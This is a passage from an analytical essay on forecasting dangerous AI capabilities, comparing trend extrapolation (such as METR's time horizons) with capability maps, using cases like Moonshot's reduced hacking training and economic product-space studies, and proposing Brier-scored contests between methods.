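A series can also end just when people need it. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that take people longer than eight hours. Because so few tasks remained that it couldn't solve, the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task set. Adding harder tasks solves this problem but partly changes what the curve measures. Longer tasks are also expensive to time. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and had estimated how long the rest would take.

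Cotra questions whether the horizon means much for very long tasks. One person usually has to debug a program from start to finish because each step depends on the last, but a project that takes a month or a year can usually be divided among several people. METR excludes work that splits up trivially, so solving 1,000 one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. If most long projects are divisible, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to run projects of almost any size, and their usefulness could rise much faster than the curve suggests. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

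### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Extrapolation works best for averages over many tasks, but a dangerous ability may depend on just one task. The dispute over emergent abilities was about whether performance on single tasks can be forecast at all. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. In one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and accuracy rose sharply at that size.

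In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If only a completely correct answer counts, a model must get every digit of a sum right, so steady progress on each digit can look like a sudden jump. When they counted the wrong digits instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved gradually. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring methods, one of which accepts only an exact match. Small tests add to the effect, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

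Schaeffer and colleagues were persuasive about these examples, and Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that strict scoring might hide gradual progress. But for many hazards the strict score is the one that matters, because an attack that is 90% correct may do nothing if an essential step is missing. To use the smoother measure, a forecaster has to find it before the ability appears and know how it translates into complete success. Phuong tried to do this by counting the bits of help that a model still needs.

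A measure that improves smoothly does not always make performance on specific tasks predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how well a model's average error at predicting text, which falls smoothly as models grow, predicts its accuracy on 46 tasks. The expected relationship held closely for only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, performance sometimes jumped, moved erratically, showed no trend or got worse as the error fell. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the error on different text, could change the pattern for the same task.

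These results concern model size and training, whereas METR's curve tracks the best models over calendar time. The small models that Lourie and colleagues studied were also much less capable on hard tasks than the models of 2026. Even so, a forecaster who knew exactly how well the next model would predict text might not know whether it could do a particular dangerous task.

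## The argument that a map beats a trend, premise by premise

A trend is little help with an ability that nobody measures, and maps promise to fill that gap. The best case for them combines five claims that researchers have mostly defended separately:

1. Dangerous abilities consist largely of components that ordinary tasks also need.
2. Models acquire these components in a stable order.
3. Forecasters can work out the order before the best models reach the dangerous abilities.
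4. An order that holds for harmless tasks also holds for hazardous ones.
5. A map of the components contains information that a single index of capability lacks.

Therefore, a forecaster with a good map will predict the next dangerous ability better than one who only extends a trend.

The argument can support a conclusion about which ability comes next and the order in which abilities arrive, but not about when they arrive, because none of the premises is about time. The first four premises build on one another. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41% (0.8⁴).

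### Shared components

Attacking software and ordinary programming both require a model to read unfamiliar code, write programs and keep track of a long task. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, saw this overlap in its own model, which got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot traced the gain to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Because some of the tasks were about security, Maier's conclusion that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose is a little generous, but those tasks were part of a mix that covered hundreds of domains, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

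However, an analyst can always find shared components after seeing the results. Guilford's team could explain almost any test result by naming another ability that the test might involve. If the components are as broad as "reasoning" or "persistence", every task needs them, and the map becomes a general index with more labels.

Researchers could answer this objection by adding or removing the training for one component, then checking whether performance changes mainly on the tasks that supposedly need it. Until someone does this systematically, we can reasonably believe that hazardous and ordinary abilities overlap, but not that anyone has a correct list of their components.

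### Developers respond to lists, and elements do not

The best evidence for a stable order is the finding by Liu and colleagues that different language models learned simple tasks in a similar sequence. Nobody was steering which abilities those models gained as they learned to predict text, but developers of the leading models do. What Mendeleev wrote about gallium could not change its melting point of 30°C, whereas a company that reads a list of dangerous capabilities can train its models towards or away from anything on it.

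Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it tried to limit the model's hacking skills by removing security-related data from two stages of training. It kept the general coding tasks. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) reports the results of the company's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
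|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points). We can't conclude that ordinary coding practice produced all the rest, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and K3 already had some knowledge of hacking.

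Other developers make similar choices. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding exploits, malware and attack methods from Beam's training data. Governments can add pressure with their own lists. China's draft export controls, described in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), name AI tools that generate malware or discover software flaws. These examples don't prove that a list caused either company's decision, since both could have known that hacking is dangerous without one.

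Training towards a named ability works too. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which covers models trained specifically for security work, reports that extra training on exploits raised a model's coverage of the capabilities in an exploit test from about 13% to 19%.

These choices make a map hard to score. Suppose its author predicts that a company's next model will be able to attack well-defended software, and the company responds by removing the relevant data. If the ability does not appear, the map may have been wrong or the warning may have worked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of feedback among the limitations of AI forecasting in general.

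A defender of maps has two good replies. First, a forecast about the first model from any developer to have an ability depends less on one company's restraint than a forecast about that company's next model. DeepSeek's model outscored the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, so the ability was available to download anyway. Second, the forecaster can state a condition, such as "if the developer does not remove security data". Moonshot showed how to check such a forecast by training one version with the data and one without. But few companies publish this comparison, and without it the forecaster can blame any miss on the condition.

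Developers' choices disrupt trends as well as maps, so they do not automatically favour the trend forecaster. However, a fitted curve adjusts to a change in training after a few new results, whereas somebody has to notice that a map's order no longer holds and redraw it.

### Working out the order in advance

Researchers can see the order in which models learn a set of abilities only if they have models that have learned them. For the most dangerous abilities, no such model exists, or it exists only inside the company that built it. Even the learning curves that Liu and colleagues reconstructed came from models that could already do the tasks.

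Trailing developers partly get around the problem, because each one that catches up gives researchers another chance to observe the order in which abilities arrive. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 82.9% on CyberGym, a benchmark that includes reproducing known software flaws, according to *Feyospace-v1*. That is almost level with Claude Mythos Preview's 83.1%. K3 lagged much further behind at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

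Someone who believed that models learn to reproduce flaws before they learn to exploit them could have predicted that Moonshot's next big gain would be in exploitation. About three months later, the version of K3.1 Pro without the data cuts solved 90.5% of the company's exploitation tasks. The forecast would have been right about the order, but Moonshot was following a path that others had already taken. The leading developers have nobody ahead of them to learn from. Trailing models provide useful evidence of whether an order repeats, but they can't show what comes after the last ability that anyone has reached.

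Forecasters can instead look for partial progress in the best models, as Phuong did by counting the bits of help a model still needed. This works if they have already chosen the right task to watch.

### From harmless tasks to hazardous ones

The fourth premise has the least direct support, since Liu and colleagues studied tasks such as spelling and translation rather than hacking.

Even when two tasks look closely related, a model can improve at one without improving at the other. *Feyospace-v1* tests the same models before and after additional coding training, using capture-the-flag contests in which the model has to break into a practice system. The effect of the training ranged from substantial harm to clear improvement. If getting better at programming can make a model worse at hacking, progress in programming is an unreliable sign of what is coming in hacking.

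*Feyospace-v1* also suggests that the result depended on whether the training data taught the security reasoning that the contests required, which supports the case for maps. A map could therefore help predict which kind of training will work if it separated this reasoning from general programming instead of having a single entry for "coding". But the forecaster would also have to know what is in the training data, and developers rarely publish much about that.

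A narrower version of the premise is easier to defend. Results on a safe stand-in, such as the laboratory task that Karnofsky proposed for biological weapons, should carry over to the dangerous ability better than results on spelling, because the stand-in is designed to require the same skills. This supports predictions about abilities that have a good stand-in, but designing one takes most of the knowledge that the map was supposed to supply.

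### What a single index hides

Kimi K3 also shows what an index can miss, since its general score would have suggested that it was much better at hacking than it was. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in hacking and mathematics. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest models finished six or seven times. Testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do.

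A sceptic can accept all this and still see no need for a map. If an index hides hacking ability, a forecaster can build a second index for hacking and extrapolate both. The sceptic can also point to ADeLe, whose 19 ratings predicted reasoning models' results on new benchmarks hardly better than a single difficulty rating did.

Defenders of the map can reply that someone had to decide to give hacking its own index and to score reproducing a flaw separately from exploiting it. A map can guide such decisions. Finding out whether its structure also improves the predictions would take an experiment, and economists have run the closest thing to one.

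### A map of exports against simple baselines

In 2007 César Hidalgo and colleagues introduced the product space, a network of the goods that countries export. It rests on an argument much like the one for capability maps. Products need underlying capabilities, such as particular skills and institutions, that nobody can observe directly. If the same countries tend to export two products, the products probably need similar capabilities, so a country that exports one should find it easier to start exporting the other.

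*Machine learning to assess relatedness* (2022) explains how to measure closeness: count the countries that export both products, then divide by the number that export the more common one. If 40 countries export radar equipment, 25 export radio transmitters and 20 export both, the closeness is 20/40, or 0.5. The forecaster then works out how close a new product is to everything the country already exports:

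score = (closeness to the country's current exports) / (closeness to all products)

Countries do move towards nearby products. According to *Shooting High or Low* (2018), a country is more likely to develop a new export when this score is higher. But a map that gets this pattern right can still predict less accurately than a simpler method.

*Relatedness in the Era of Machine Learning* (Tacchella, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2021) compared the product space with simple alternatives. Each method predicted which barely exported products a country would export competitively five years later. One alternative ignored the relations between products and ranked them by how much of each the country already exported. Among the 1,000 most confident predictions, this method was right more than twice as often as the product space.

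A network with random links did almost as well as the product space on the same measure. Countries with many exports tend to add more, and they score high on any network because they already have many products. Much of the map's apparent success came from this general factor. When Tacchella and colleagues scored each country's ten most likely products separately, which removes that advantage, the random network did much worse, but the product space still did no better than the simple ranking.

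They attribute the product space's weak predictions to the data rather than the idea. The method has to estimate the closeness of about 12.5 million pairs of products using data from some 170 countries, which leaves many of the estimates mostly noise. Decision-tree programs that learned from whole patterns of exports were right 4.5 times as often as the product space among the top 1,000 predictions, and also beat the simple ranking.

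Albora, Pietronero and colleagues (2021), in *Product Progression*, show that such an advantage can be small. They used data up to 2013 to predict new exports in 2018. Of the ten products their best program rated most likely for each country, an average of 0.58 were correct, compared with 0.39 for the simple ranking. That is about 50% more, but still only one correct prediction in 17.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the simple ranking assumes that countries stay roughly where they are, while a trend in AI extends rapid growth. The result still counts against the assumption that a sensible map must help. The intuitive map predicted less well than the simple ranking, and the maps that predicted better were built from data on thousands of products in well over 100 countries. Someone mapping AI abilities has far fewer independent developers to learn from, and many of their models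 resemble one another.

### What old technology forecasts suggest

Studies of past technology forecasts compare trends with other methods more directly, although none of the methods was a capability map. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but experts made the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

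*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked forecasts of events at least ten years away. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years.

| Method | Successful forecasts | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 (48%) | 3 |
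| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 (41%) | 1 |
| Models | 41 of 109 (38%) | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 (30%) | 4 |
| Expert judgement | 10 of 61 (16%) | 1 |

The ranking depends on very few documents. All the expert forecasts in the table come from one document published in 1964. The three documents that used quantitative trends had success rates from 20% to 68%, a wider spread than between the methods. The documents also covered different subjects, and urban population is easier to extrapolate than the arrival of an invention.

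In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) says he commissioned Mullins's study but found it hard to learn much from. Most old forecasts came without probabilities, and nobody had made simple baseline forecasts of the same events. He was also unconvinced by the random guesses that both studies used for comparison.

The closest historical precedent for a list of dangerous capabilities is a list of expected inventions. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a review found fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. A likely reason is that steady growth in computing power made many applications only a matter of time. If so, the list did best where its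 predictions rested on a strong trend.

### A fair contest

Nobody has yet tested whether a capability map predicts future dangerous abilities better than a trend does. Muehlhauser's complaints about past forecasts are a good guide to designing such a test. One forecast from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and no one can say whether it came true. To avoid that problem, each place on the map would need a specific task, a pass mark, a number of attempts and a deadline, all fixed in advance.

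Somebody other than the map's designer should choose the tasks and include some that the map implies models will still fail. The organisers should fix the trend's starting year before seeing any results, because on METR's data that choice alone moved one forecast by 17 months. For a task that nobody has measured, the trend forecaster could use how long it takes people or a single difficulty rating. Both forecasters would then give a probability for each task.

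The Brier score is a standard way to mark such forecasts. If p is the probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), then:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always gives 50% scores 0.25. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Hazardous task | Trend | Map | Outcome | Trend's penalty | Map's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
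| A | 80% | 90% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| C | 50% | 70% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| D | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.17** | **0.09** |

The map wins in this example, mainly because its user was sceptical about task B. If a model had managed task B just before the deadline, the trend would have won by 0.12 to 0.19. Four tasks are far too few, because when the gaps between the forecasters vary this much, it would take about 16 independent tasks for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. Real tasks are not independent, since one unusually strong model could complete several at once.

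Squaring the errors matters because it rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the expected penalty is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected penalty is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a penalty of 0.21 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. If the penalty were the size of the error instead of its square, the same person would do better by claiming certainty.

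These scores mix up which abilities appear with when they appear. To test order separately, the forecasters could also give the probability that A will arrive before B, and do the same for the other five pairs among the four tasks. Forecasts based on a map could score better than those based on a trend for the pairs but worse for the deadlines, as we would expect if maps are better than trends at predicting order but not dates.

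### Letting a map choose and a trend date

Forecasters could combine the two methods by using a map to decide what to measure, then extending a trend in the measurements to estimate a date. Fye and colleagues found that experts and quantitative methods are good at different things, which gives some support for dividing the work this way.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dangerous task has four necessary components. The best models succeed at three of them 95% of the time but at the fourth only 20% of the time. The odds of success on the fourth have been doubling every four months. To reach 80%, they must rise from 0.25 to 4:

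4 months × log₂(4 / 0.25) = 16 months

If the components succeed or fail independently, models would then complete the whole task about 69% of the time (0.95³ × 0.8). The average score across the four components is already 76%, so a forecaster who tracked only that average might expect the danger much sooner. This forecast uses the map to choose which component to track and the trend to estimate the 16 months.

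A new test has no past scores, but evaluators can produce them by running it on older models, as METR did with models going back to 2019. This works only if the older models score above zero. The component that seems to be holding models back can also change, as Gemini's and Astra's results on exploiting flaws suggest, so evaluators would have to keep testing all the components.

Publishing the test raises again the problem that developers respond to lists. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and recommend keeping some tests under strict access controls. They also recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones. These would suit the combined method well, because progress on a component can settle a forecast long before anyone completes the dangerous task.

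Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, would prefer governments to rely less on prediction. They note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, yet Britain's plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Their method combines three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, to produce eight scenarios for each type of threat. Officials then ask which powers and resources they would need in each scenario.

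This is a sensible use of a grid, because people can prepare for a scenario without believing it will happen. But officials still have to decide what to prepare first. Mengesha and colleagues had time to assess only 13 of the 65 government powers and resources on their list. Even a rough forecast of which danger is closest would help them choose which to assess next.
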